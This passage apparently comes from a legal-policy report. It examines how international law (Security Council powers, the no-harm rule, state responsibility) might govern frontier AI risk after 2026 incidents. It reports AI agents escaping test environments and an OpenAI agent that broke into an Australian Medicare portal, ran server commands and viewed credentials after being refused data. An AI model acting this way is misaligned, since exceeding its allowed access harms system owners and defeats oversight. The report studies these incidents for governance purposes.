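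France convened the fourth meeting on 23 September 2026. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026), Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister who chaired it, writes that serious accidents had occurred at OpenAI and Anthropic although both had promised to make their models more secure, and that France judged the risk grave enough for the Council to take up. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first Council meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (ABC Color, 2026) lists the four questions set for discussion. They covered the risks to peace, the proper response, diplomatic and confidence-building measures, and ways to evaluate and verify models as fast as companies develop them, but did not mention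 binding measures.

Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, told ambassadors that the agents' actions this summer "would be crimes if committed by a human". Stanciuc reports that Bengio called for licensing frontier AI and rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that misuse and loss of control were serious enough for the Security Council to consider. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he suggested common standards for testing models and "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted stronger verification and an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in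 San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He supported standards for capabilities, safeguards and incident reporting, set by governments that answer to their people, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also asked for stronger standards on disclosing incidents, but he argued that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI. The executives' support for common rules is partly self-interested, because the rules would also bind their rivals. In these reports, none of the executives asks the Council to use its power to give orders.

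The permanent members' speeches are better evidence of what the Council might do, and they differed widely. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN, while Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on controls for itself. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, which could mean a global rule or something much weaker. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that the Council should focus on sharing best practices, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme" (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). The United States would almost certainly veto a resolution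 that set up such a scheme, and Russia might too.

RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of AI development. The three earlier meetings had not led to a resolution on AI safety either. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Global Digital Compact, told podcast host Goldberg that the Council has followed the UN's discussions of AI rather than led them.

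### Resolution 1540 and how it has worked

The Council has once before ordered every state to regulate private actors because of a dangerous technology. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist, confessed to passing on nuclear technology. His network had supplied Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrains governments but has no clause on such private sellers.

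The five permanent members negotiated a text among themselves for months and gave it to the ten elected members in March 2004. Many states outside the Council spoke at an open debate in April, and several objected to 15 countries making law for everyone. The sponsors made some changes. At China's insistence, for example, they removed a reference to intercepting shipments. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004 by 15 votes to none.

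The resolution states that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is a threat to international peace, and the Council adopted it under Chapter VII. It forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain such weapons. It also orders every state to pass and enforce laws against those actors, and to control materials that could be used to make the weapons. Each government chooses its own statutes and penalties, as long as they are "appropriate" and "effective".

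To monitor this, the Council set up a committee of its own 15 members, assisted by a group of experts. The resolution only "calls upon" states to send a first report within six months, and two years later 62 of the UN's 191 members had still not done so. The committee compares each country's laws with the resolution in a table, asks for missing information and matches states that need help with others that offer it. It does not inspect laboratories or impose penalties. Nearly all states have now reported at least once, and in 2022 the Council extended the committee's mandate to 2032.

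Resolution 1540 binds all states but is only weakly enforceable. A report that a law exists is weak evidence that anybody enforces it, and the Council has never sanctioned a state merely for failing to pass the laws the resolution requires. The resolution did get many governments to legislate, or at least to review their existing laws, without each of them first having to join a treaty.

### An AI resolution on the same model

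A drafter could follow the structure of Resolution 1540 quite closely. The middle column below is a sketch of what each clause might become.

| Resolution 1540 | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: the spread of the weapons threatens peace | Loss of control over frontier models, and their use by private groups to cause mass harm, threaten peace | States disagree about how likely loss of control is |
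| Paragraph 1: no state support for non-state actors seeking the weapons | No state support for private groups that use AI to make such weapons or attack vital services | Much of this repeats existing duties |
| Paragraph 2: laws against private manufacture and possession | Laws that forbid companies to train or test models above a capability threshold without secure containment | States have not agreed on a threshold |
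| Paragraph 3(a) and (b): accounting for materials and protecting them | A national register of frontier models, and protection of their weights against theft | Regulators need access and skilled staff |
| Paragraph 3(c) and (d): border and export controls | Controls on transfers of unpublished weights | Copies of published models are beyond recall |
| Paragraph 4: a committee and national reports | A committee, national reports and rapid notice of serious accidents | Companies hold most of the facts |
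| Paragraph 5: no change to rights and duties under weapons treaties | No change to existing treaties, and a statement protecting peaceful uses of AI | Dangerous and peaceful uses often need the same model |
| Paragraphs 6 and 7: control lists and help for states that need it | A shared list of dangerous capabilities, and help with testing | Much of the expertise sits in a few countries |

Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw the making of biological weapons by private actors, whatever tools they use, so Amodei's proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons would add less than it seems to. A new resolution could usefully extend the duty to companies whose models might help someone make such weapons, for instance by requiring them to test for this ability before releasing a model.

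The containment clause would have mattered more in July 2026, because it would have required the United States to have a law on secure testing in force, and that law would have covered OpenAI's internal research prototype. A duty to report accidents might also have alerted a regulator to the warning signs of late May, if the definition of a serious accident included forbidden internet access that had not yet led to a break-in.

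An AI resolution would need to change Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which is a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". A company with a government licence to train frontier models could argue that this definition does not cover it. The new definition would have to expressly include developers, licensed or not.

### Objections to the Council as lawmaker

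Many lawyers hold that the Charter gave the Council emergency powers for particular crises, and that it should not write permanent rules for the world. In 1995 the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia observed that the UN system has no legislature in the technical sense. A Council resolution also avoids the usual requirement of consent, so a state that would never ratify an AI treaty could be bound by a text it had no part in negotiating.

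The Charter's text only partly supports this objection. Article 41 does not confine the Council to particular crises, and the same judges read its list of measures as examples, which allowed the Council to create their tribunal. Every UN member also accepted Article 25 when it joined. Most governments did not treat Resolution 1540 as unlawful, since they reported under it and later Councils renewed it. The objection is stronger as a warning about what a resolution should contain. In 2004 the Council could build on treaties that had already condemned biological and chemical weapons. States have no comparable agreement on how much AI capability is too much or what secure containment means, so the Council would have to invent the standard as well as impose it. This is a good reason to begin with accident reporting and the protection of model weights, where the content is less disputed, and to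 give the resolution an expiry date so that a treaty can replace it.

A more serious obstacle is that the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto any order that would burden their own developers. Resolution 1540 passed because it required little of the permanent members, who kept their own nuclear weapons and agreed to deny such weapons to terrorists and smugglers. A containment rule, by contrast, would restrict American and Chinese companies first.

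Their interests do overlap in places, since neither government gains if a private group makes a pathogen or steals a model's weights. The Straits Times reports that before their leaders met on 24 September, the two countries had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. If such an arrangement lasts, the Council could extend part of it to all states, and a reluctant permanent member could let the resolution pass by abstaining. The Council has no similar opportunity at present to create a licensing system for frontier AI, because the United States rejects any global regulation.

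Critics also fear that the Council might press a small country over a badly supervised data centre and ignore a worse failure in California or Hangzhou. Dwan told Goldberg that during the talks on the Global Digital Compact, some developing countries already suspected that "safety" was a way to deny them the technology, as in another non-proliferation treaty. A drafter could answer part of this concern by tying duties to a model's capabilities, so that they fell mainly on the countries with frontier developers, and by promising other countries help with testing. Enforcement would still be unequal. If the United States or China failed to carry out the resolution, any sanctions would need a further vote, which the offending government could veto.

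## The duty to prevent harm across borders

Under a long-standing rule of customary international law, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. This no-harm rule already binds the United States and China. Either country could veto a Security Council order to control its dangerous AI tests, but no state can veto customary law. The rule suits AI better than most of international law does because it covers damage by private companies and even by unknown persons, and it judges a government by the care it took.

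### Smelter fumes, sea mines and pulp mills

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The two governments went to arbitration, and the final award in 1941 held Canada responsible, even though the smelter was privately owned, and limited the smelter's emissions. The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the official text of the Court's climate opinion, traces the duty to prevent environmental harm back to this award. But the arbitrators required a case of "serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" of injury, and the damage before them was already visible, so the award gives little guidance on dangers that have not yet caused harm.

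In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known of the minefield, and it had not warned the ships. The Court relied on every state's obligation not to "knowingly" allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. The judges would not presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, but they let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference, since Albania controlled the area where the evidence lay. A government that complained about a secret AI test abroad would also need to be allowed to prove the other state's knowledge by inference.

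The ICJ set out what the rule requires in practice in 2010, in the pulp mills case between Argentina and Uruguay. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. Passing a law is not enough, because the state must also monitor how operators behave. It must assess the likely cross-border effects of a risky industrial project before the project begins. The court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by authorising the mills without first informing the joint river commission, but it rejected the substantive claims because Argentina could not prove harmful pollution.

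The International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts that drafts and codifies international law, had set out a fuller version in 2001, in its articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles cover activities that international law permits. According to a UN note on this work, the ordinary rules on wrongful acts do not cover damage from lawful and careful conduct. Under the articles, a state should authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess their risks, notify and consult other states that might be affected, and warn them at once in an emergency. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, so the articles are binding only where they restate customary international law.

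The ILC's articles define "risk" to include a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, which would seem to cover catastrophic AI risk. But the articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and it is far from obvious that training a model has any beyond the data centre's use of power and water.

### Care, caution and cooperation in the climate opinion

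In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, requested by the General Assembly, the ICJ concluded that the no-harm rule applies to global environmental dangers, even where many states and companies contribute and one state's share is hard to isolate. The Court rejected some governments' argument that the rule covered only direct damage from one country to another, as at Trail. By the American Society of International Law's count, this was only the fifth unanimous opinion in the Court's history.

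The Court judges a state's conduct by the standard of due diligence. A state breaches its duty if it fails to take the measures within its power, not merely because harm occurs. Those measures include laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that reach private operators. A government that never regulates its companies is therefore responsible for its own failure to act, whether or not the companies' acts are legally attributed to the state.

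The Court gave precaution a smaller role than many campaigners wanted. Under the precautionary principle, as worded in the 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where serious or irreversible damage threatens. The Court listed this among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules, but did not rank it as a separate customary duty. It agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), the court for disputes about the oceans, that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Precaution therefore has legal force as part of the duty of care. A resolution by a body of international lawyers, the Institut de Droit International (2025), likewise includes precautionary measures in due diligence where an activity may cause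 serious or irreversible environmental harm beyond national borders.

The Court tied the duty to cooperate to the no-harm rule because states acting separately may achieve nothing useful against a shared danger. It added that a state may not present its contribution as purely voluntary and therefore exempt from scrutiny. If the duty extended to AI, this would weaken the position of governments that describe all their work on AI safety as voluntary.

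### What the duty would ask of a state that hosts a frontier developer

*Handle with Care*, a chapter by Coco and Dias (2023), treats the risks of AI technology as a subject for due diligence. Just Security, a law and policy site, says that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they let developers build or deploy AI agents on their territory. That qualifier is fair, for reasons given later. If the rule does cover AI, a court would ask what the state could foresee, what it could do, how bad the harm might be, and which measures one could reasonably expect.

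**Foreseeability.** In the Corfu case, Britain had to show that Albania knew of a particular minefield. It would be hard to show that the US or Chinese government knew of a particular experiment. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but a government does not automatically know what its companies know. The ICJ's climate opinion partly closes this gap. As a University of Auckland commentary notes, the court expects states to "actively pursue" the scientific information they need to assess a risk, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by failing to ask.

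Published warnings make it harder for a government to plead ignorance. The 2023 Bletchley declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed, referred to possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models, so it is good evidence of the risks those governments had in mind. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned about unreliable controls in July 2026, and the break-ins that OpenAI and other developers have disclosed support that warning. Before that summer, a host government could perhaps have called an escape from a test environment speculative, but it can no longer do so, at least for accidents of this type.

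The European Court of Human Rights gave great weight to a similar warning in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Experts had reported to the authorities that methane might explode at an Istanbul rubbish tip. The authorities did not act, and two years later an explosion killed 39 people living beside the tip. For the Court, it was enough that the report identified the danger and that the authorities had time to respond, even though the report gave no date or probability.

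The 2026 incidents show that AI agents can escape a badly built test and enter computers that nobody told them to enter. They are much weaker evidence that a system could permanently evade human control or help to kill millions of people. The incidents therefore do not make all these dangers equally foreseeable, and a claimant would do well to distinguish between them.

The ICJ expects more of states with greater capacity, meaning money, expertise and strong institutions. The United States and China could hardly claim to lack resources, but they might say that their officials cannot yet evaluate frontier models well. This explains a slow start better than it explains a failure to recruit and train people. A poorer country that hosts a data centre but has no specialists could claim limited means, though the Court adds that these excuse neither undue delay nor complete inaction.

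The law demands more care as harm becomes more probable and more serious. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, highlights this sliding scale in the ICJ's reasoning. A test that might expose some customer records needs less supervision than one that might disable hospitals. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" partly because the science was beyond dispute. Scientists disagree about catastrophic AI risk, so a court would probably hesitate to call the standard for AI as a whole "stringent".

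**Measures.** The authorities do not prescribe one regulatory system. They do suggest four kinds of measure for a state that hosts a frontier developer.

| Measure | Legal basis | What it might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The ILC articles call for prior authorisation | Official permission before a company trains or tests models above a capability threshold |
| Testing | The pulp mills case and the climate opinion require risk assessment | A check of what a model can do, and of its containment, before a dangerous experiment |
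| Incident notice | The Corfu case and the ILC articles require warnings | Developers report to a regulator, and the state warns others abroad |
| Supervision | The pulp mills case requires vigilance in enforcement | Inspectors who can enter test sites and order a halt |

Licensing has the weakest support of the four. The ILC included it, but other forms of control might also count as appropriate measures. The ICJ has clearly backed risk assessment in environmental cases, and a state could apply it to AI without much difficulty. Assessing OpenAI's July test, for example, would have meant checking whether the agents could reach the internet through flaws in their environment and what they might do online.

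Requiring companies to report incidents to the government would cost the least to adopt. If OpenAI's agents had broken into foreign hospitals, the US government would have had a duty to warn once it knew, and it could have learned of the danger promptly only if the company had to tell it. Supervision costs more because a government needs inspectors who understand the experiments. Laws passed by individual American states would count towards the country's record, because international law treats the United States as a single state.

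The July break-in probably did not breach the no-harm rule, since both companies involved were American. It matters because a future break-in could cross a border and breach the rule.

It may also be unclear which state is the host. A company can have its office in one country, run its model in a second and serve a user in a third. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that cross-border harms are built into AI's global supply chains and that uneven national oversight is likely to make them more frequent. The no-harm rule still works reasonably well in such cases, because each state owes care for the part of the activity under its own jurisdiction or control. The state that supervises the developer would normally have the most to do.

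### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, take a more ambitious route to a similar place. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it reaches beyond the environment.
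2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to life, as well as to refrain from killing them.
3. Read with precaution, this obligation covers grave threats whose probability nobody knows, and extinction caused by AI is such a threat.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

They support the first premise with treaties on climate, biodiversity, the seas, chemicals and biotechnology, and with a trade agreement that lets governments take provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient. They add that environmental law was always partly about protecting people. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration warned that humanity's power to transform the environment could do "incalculable harm" if used carelessly, which sounds much like what experts now say about AI.

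The second premise has solid support. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, says that states must respond with due diligence to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has died. The European Court of Human Rights has found such duties in cases about mudslides, a reservoir and the Istanbul rubbish tip. Private companies owe no direct duties under human rights law, as Druzin and colleagues concede, but the state must control them.

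The argument depends mostly on the third premise. As evidence that the threat is real, the article cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It argues that states must not wait for proof, because the stakes are so high and the chance of correcting a mistake is so small, but it does not claim that extinction is likely.

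The content of the conclusion comes from the European cases, which required a state to regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of AI regulation to later work. They raise the possibility of requiring developers to prove their products safe before selling them, but admit that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. The ICJ rejected a reversed burden of proof in the pulp mills case.

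### Is precaution general law?

The article's footnotes contain much of the case against the first premise. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, ITLOS described only a "trend" towards precaution becoming customary law. Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. European Union courts have also applied precaution to health and consumer safety, but under EU law, which does not bind the United States or China.

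The climate opinion, issued a few months after the article first appeared, partly supports each side. The ICJ did not declare precaution a separate duty, even for the environment. But it held that due diligence already includes a precautionary element, so a claimant who can establish a duty of due diligence no longer needs the first premise. For AI, the question is then whether a duty of due diligence exists, which is narrower and probably easier for a claimant to argue successfully.

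Few lawyers would dispute the weaker claim that precaution can justify a state's decision to act. WTO judges have accepted that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted risky AI products could use the same reasoning if a trading partner complained. But this reasoning only permits a state to act, so it does not help against a government that prefers to do nothing.

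### Does the right to life protect people abroad?

The Covenant obliges each state to protect individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The ICJ has long read this to include people abroad over whom a state exercises jurisdiction, as in occupied territory. The United States has no comparable control over a person in Kenya whose hospital fails because of an accident in a Californian laboratory.

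Druzin and colleagues answer with a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad from activities on its own territory. They overstate the position when they call the opinion's application to AI clear. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries over their emissions, because those countries did not have jurisdiction over them. In 2025 the International Court of Justice declined to settle when a state exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. The Inter-American opinion also does not bind the states that matter most here. The United States never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and it rejects the view that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people outside its territory. China has signed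 the Covenant but not ratified it. A claim against China would have to rest on a customary right to life, and it is even less certain how far that right applies across borders.

This difficulty can be avoided in the case of extinction, because an event that killed everyone would also kill everyone in the host state. The United States has a duty to protect the lives of its own residents, and protecting them from a global catastrophe would also protect people in Kenya. The argument therefore needs a duty to foreigners only when the harm would fall solely on people abroad. The no-harm rule fits those cases better, because one state owes that duty directly to another.

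### Does the rule cover harm through software?

The ILC's limit to physical consequences includes AI harms such as an epidemic or a power cut that stops hospital ventilators, but excludes stolen passwords and copied test answers. The ILC's commentary also requires the harm to flow from the physical nature of the activity itself. For example, storing weapons carries a risk of accidental explosion, but the commentary does not treat their use in a war as a consequence of storing them. On this view, an AI agent that escapes and damages a foreign power station arguably resembles the explosion, though a strict lawyer would object that software has no physical quality. A terrorist's misuse of a published model looks more like the war, since the harm depends on another person's decision.

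The Corfu rule has no such limit and protects the rights of other states whatever the means of interference. Many governments accept that it applies to computer networks, and more than a dozen, including France, Germany and Japan, treat due diligence there as a legal obligation. Costa Rica also extends the no-harm duty to non-physical damage through digital systems, including disinformation campaigns. But when UN members agreed on norms for cyberspace in 2015, they wrote only that states "should not" knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, and called the norm voluntary. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation of due diligence.

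So the claimant has a difficult choice between two versions of the rule. The environmental version can apply despite scientific uncertainty, but it concerns physical harm. The Corfu version can cover any kind of interference, but it requires knowledge, which is harder to establish when experts still dispute the danger. A serious AI accident abroad with physical effects could satisfy both versions. A covert intrusion that only copied data might satisfy neither until the host government learned of it.

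The best reply to the sceptics is that a rule about damage should apply regardless of the tool that causes it. If a state must stop fumes from crossing a border and ruining a farm, it would be odd to let it ignore a program that crosses the border and wrecks the farm's irrigation pumps. This argument is persuasive for physical damage. It is not settled law for purely digital harm, because enough states have declined to adopt it despite having had years to do so.

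### How low a probability is enough?

The ILC counts a low probability of disaster as a risk, and the ICJ weighs probability and severity together. If a court did this by multiplying them, even a small chance of extinction would outweigh almost any other risk. A one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people equals 800,000 expected deaths, more than most industrial accidents would cause even if they were certain to happen. Anyone could then create a legal duty by imagining a terrible enough event and assigning it a small probability.

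The requirement of "plausible indications" prevents this, because there must be evidence that the danger is real before any weighing begins. The researchers' survey is some evidence, but it records a belief that catastrophe could happen without explaining how. Test results and the 2026 incidents are stronger evidence because they show particular controls failing, and they support a duty to contain dangerous experiments. Judges deciding whether they also make extinction plausible in the legal sense would find qualified experts on both sides.

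Human rights bodies have also been cautious about distant threats. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, a 2022 case before the Human Rights Committee about rising seas in the Torres Strait, to show that a threat 10 to 15 years away can come within the right to life. The Committee did consider the threat, but it found violations only of other rights, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islands. A government with an AI policy under way could also argue that it still has time, but that argument is weaker if a system might escape control within days and no later measure could bring it back.

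Critics add that regulation has costs. The legal scholar John McGinnis considers the benefits of AI certain and the danger speculative, and would postpone regulation of existential risk until more is known. Druzin and colleagues respond that the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures, meaning measures that achieve a given level of safety at low cost, and does not require proof that the benefits exceed the costs. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution who accepts it for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that states should do nothing, but it does not show how much a state must do. Inexpensive measures such as incident reports are much easier to defend on this basis than a ban on new models.

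### The duty that survives

The objections weaken the first premise too much for it to support a general duty to regulate AI because of extinction risk. They weaken the no-harm rule less. Under that rule, once there are plausible signs that frontier developers' work could do significant physical damage in other countries, the state that hosts them must take reasonable care to prevent it. At a minimum, the state must stay informed about dangerous tests and have some legal power to correct or stop unsafe ones. It must also warn any other country that it learns is in danger.

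A modest reporting law, with competent officials to follow up the reports, might satisfy this duty for now, though the standard would rise as the evidence of danger grew. The duty would not oblige a government to license every frontier model, ban a line of research, or make companies prove that their products are safe. The general duty of care is disputed where the harm stays inside computers. The case for a duty to warn is stronger there, because that duty depends on what the state actually knows.

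## Legal consequences when a state fails in its duties

A government that takes too little care over its AI companies may break international law. The rules of state responsibility determine when a state has committed a wrong, what it then owes, and what an injured state can demand. The International Law Commission produced its first report on the subject in 1956 and finished its articles in 2001. *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, by Bodansky and Crook, counts them among the Commission's longest projects. The UN General Assembly annexed the articles to a resolution, *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), in which governments took note of them and left open whether to turn them into a treaty. Governments still have not done so, but courts treat most of the articles as customary law.

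The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) set out a fixed order for assessing a claim. The conduct must be attributable to the state, it must breach one of the state's obligations, and no recognised defence may excuse it. The state must then stop the conduct, give assurances if the circumstances call for them, and repair the injury. It becomes responsible as soon as it commits the wrong, whether or not a court ever rules on it. The Commission deliberately left the content of the obligations to other rules, so a claimant in a case about AI must rely on a duty from elsewhere, such as the no-harm rule.

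### What happened at the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave one of its agents a research question during an internal evaluation. Infobae's *OpenAI dice que su respuesta ante la infiltración en la sanidad australiana* (2026) describes the question as being about public spending on medicines for skin disease in the Australian state of Victoria. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament, puts the break-in at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

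OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server through its public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or credentials, but Infobae reported that the agent did view credentials.

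OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, but used an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

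Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, disclosed the break-in to reporters in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that it may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

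### Legal analysis: whose conduct was it?

Australia has not publicly accused the United States of breaking international law over the portal, so this claim is hypothetical. Australia would first have to connect the break-in to the US government. The acts of a ministry or an army automatically count as the state's own, but a private company's acts count only in a few situations.

A company's conduct can count as the state's when the law gives the company public authority, as when a government hires a private firm to guard prisoners. If Congress authorised a laboratory to inspect its rivals' models, its inspections could count as American conduct, but research for its own products would not.

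A state is also responsible for the conduct of a company that acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ applied this rule strictly in its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom the United States had armed, trained and paid. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. A research grant or a defence contract is a much weaker link than the United States had with the contras. But a state would be responsible if its intelligence agency hired a laboratory to probe a foreign network, and it could not easily disclaim responsibility if the laboratory's AI agent went beyond its instructions.

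Finally, a state can become responsible for others' conduct by adopting it afterward. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini and the Iranian government endorsed the occupation and chose to prolong it. The ICJ therefore attributed the continued occupation to Iran, but not the initial seizure. If US officials had taken the Medicare files from OpenAI and defended the break-in as a service to the country, Australia could have argued that the United States had adopted it. Silence would not be enough, and a few approving words probably would not be either.

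A commercial laboratory that tests its own models will therefore usually meet none of these criteria for attributing its conduct to the state. States can agree on a different rule, as they did in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes governments responsible for their private companies' activities in space as well as their own. An AI treaty could copy that clause. Until one does, Australia would have to base its claim on what the US government itself failed to do. The International Law Commission counts omissions as well as actions as conduct, and in the Tehran case Iran was responsible even for the first days because it had not protected the embassy.

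### Legal analysis: breach and defences

A breach of a duty of care does not depend on intent, so Australia would not have to prove that US officials intended the break-in. But it would have to prove that the duty covers intrusion through software, which the United States disputes. It would also have to prove that US officials knew or should have known of the danger, that they did not take reasonable steps to reduce it, and that the harm was significant.

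The timing weakens Australia's case. The agent entered the portal about a month before Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its own servers, so in June the US government had general warnings about AI but much less evidence of this particular danger. Australia's own 2017 position on cyberspace is that a state should take reasonable steps to stop a wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to stop it. Press accounts concentrate on what OpenAI knew and give no sign that US officials knew of the break-in before Australia did.

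Australia's stronger argument is that the United States had no adequate system for finding out about the break-in. OpenAI knew by 12 August. If federal law had required it to report immediately, the US government could have warned Australia about four weeks before the email arrived. California has required frontier developers to report some incidents since January 2026, but its law mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of possible catastrophe, so it probably did not cover this one. A claim over the late warning would be smaller than one over the break-in itself, because the agent had already left the portal.

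Harm is the weakest part of the claim. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese himself described the direct implications as minor, though he added that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. A court, however, awards reparation for the injury that occurred.

The articles may excuse a proven breach on grounds of consent, self-defence, lawful countermeasures, force majeure, distress or necessity. American lawyers might argue that Australia consented by inviting the public to use the portal, but permission to look up figures does not cover getting round a refusal. Force majeure requires an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes performing the duty materially impossible. An unpredictable agent makes supervision harder, which is not enough. The other defences fit even less well, and the United States would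 be more likely to deny that it had owed the duty.

### Proof and causation with AI agents

OpenAI held nearly all the evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the break-in might not have been discovered without the company's email. OpenAI was then searching about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, using some 7,000 specialised processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Few governments could repeat that search even if they had the data. The ICJ can ask a state for documents, but it has no power to make a company produce its logs.

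In the Corfu Channel case, Britain used inference to prove what Albania knew. Inference would help less here, because usually only the company running an AI test observes it. In another incident, the developer might not come forward, and investigators might see only traffic from a rented server. Identifying the model would not identify the user, because thousands of customers may run the same one. If the model's weights are public, even the developer may have no record of who is using it.

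Causation is harder still to prove. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no compensation because Bosnia had not shown that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had met that duty. To claim compensation, Australia would likewise have to show that, say, an American rule on secure testing would have stopped this agent on 18 June. Engineers could rerun the test with the missing safeguard in place, but an agent may act differently each time, so the results would at best give a probability that the safeguard would have worked.

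The International Court of Justice has occasionally made causation easier to prove. In 2022 it required Uganda, which had occupied the Congolese district of Ituri, to show that particular injuries there did not result from its failures as an occupying power. The Court awarded Congo $325 million; Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. A government has far less control over a laboratory it regulates than an occupier has over territory, so a court would not readily apply the same reasoning to that government. Doing so would be fairer if the host state had refused to obtain or hand over the logs.

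### Legal analysis: what the United States would owe

If Australia still proved its claim, the United States would first have to end any continuing breach. The agent was no longer in the portal, but a lack of supervision could still be going on. Australia could also ask for assurances that the breach would not be repeated. Germany sought such an assurance at the ICJ after Arizona executed two German brothers without telling them of their right to consular help, and in 2001 the Court accepted a US programme to train officials as a sufficient general assurance. A federal rule requiring laboratories to report foreign break-ins promptly might serve the same purpose.

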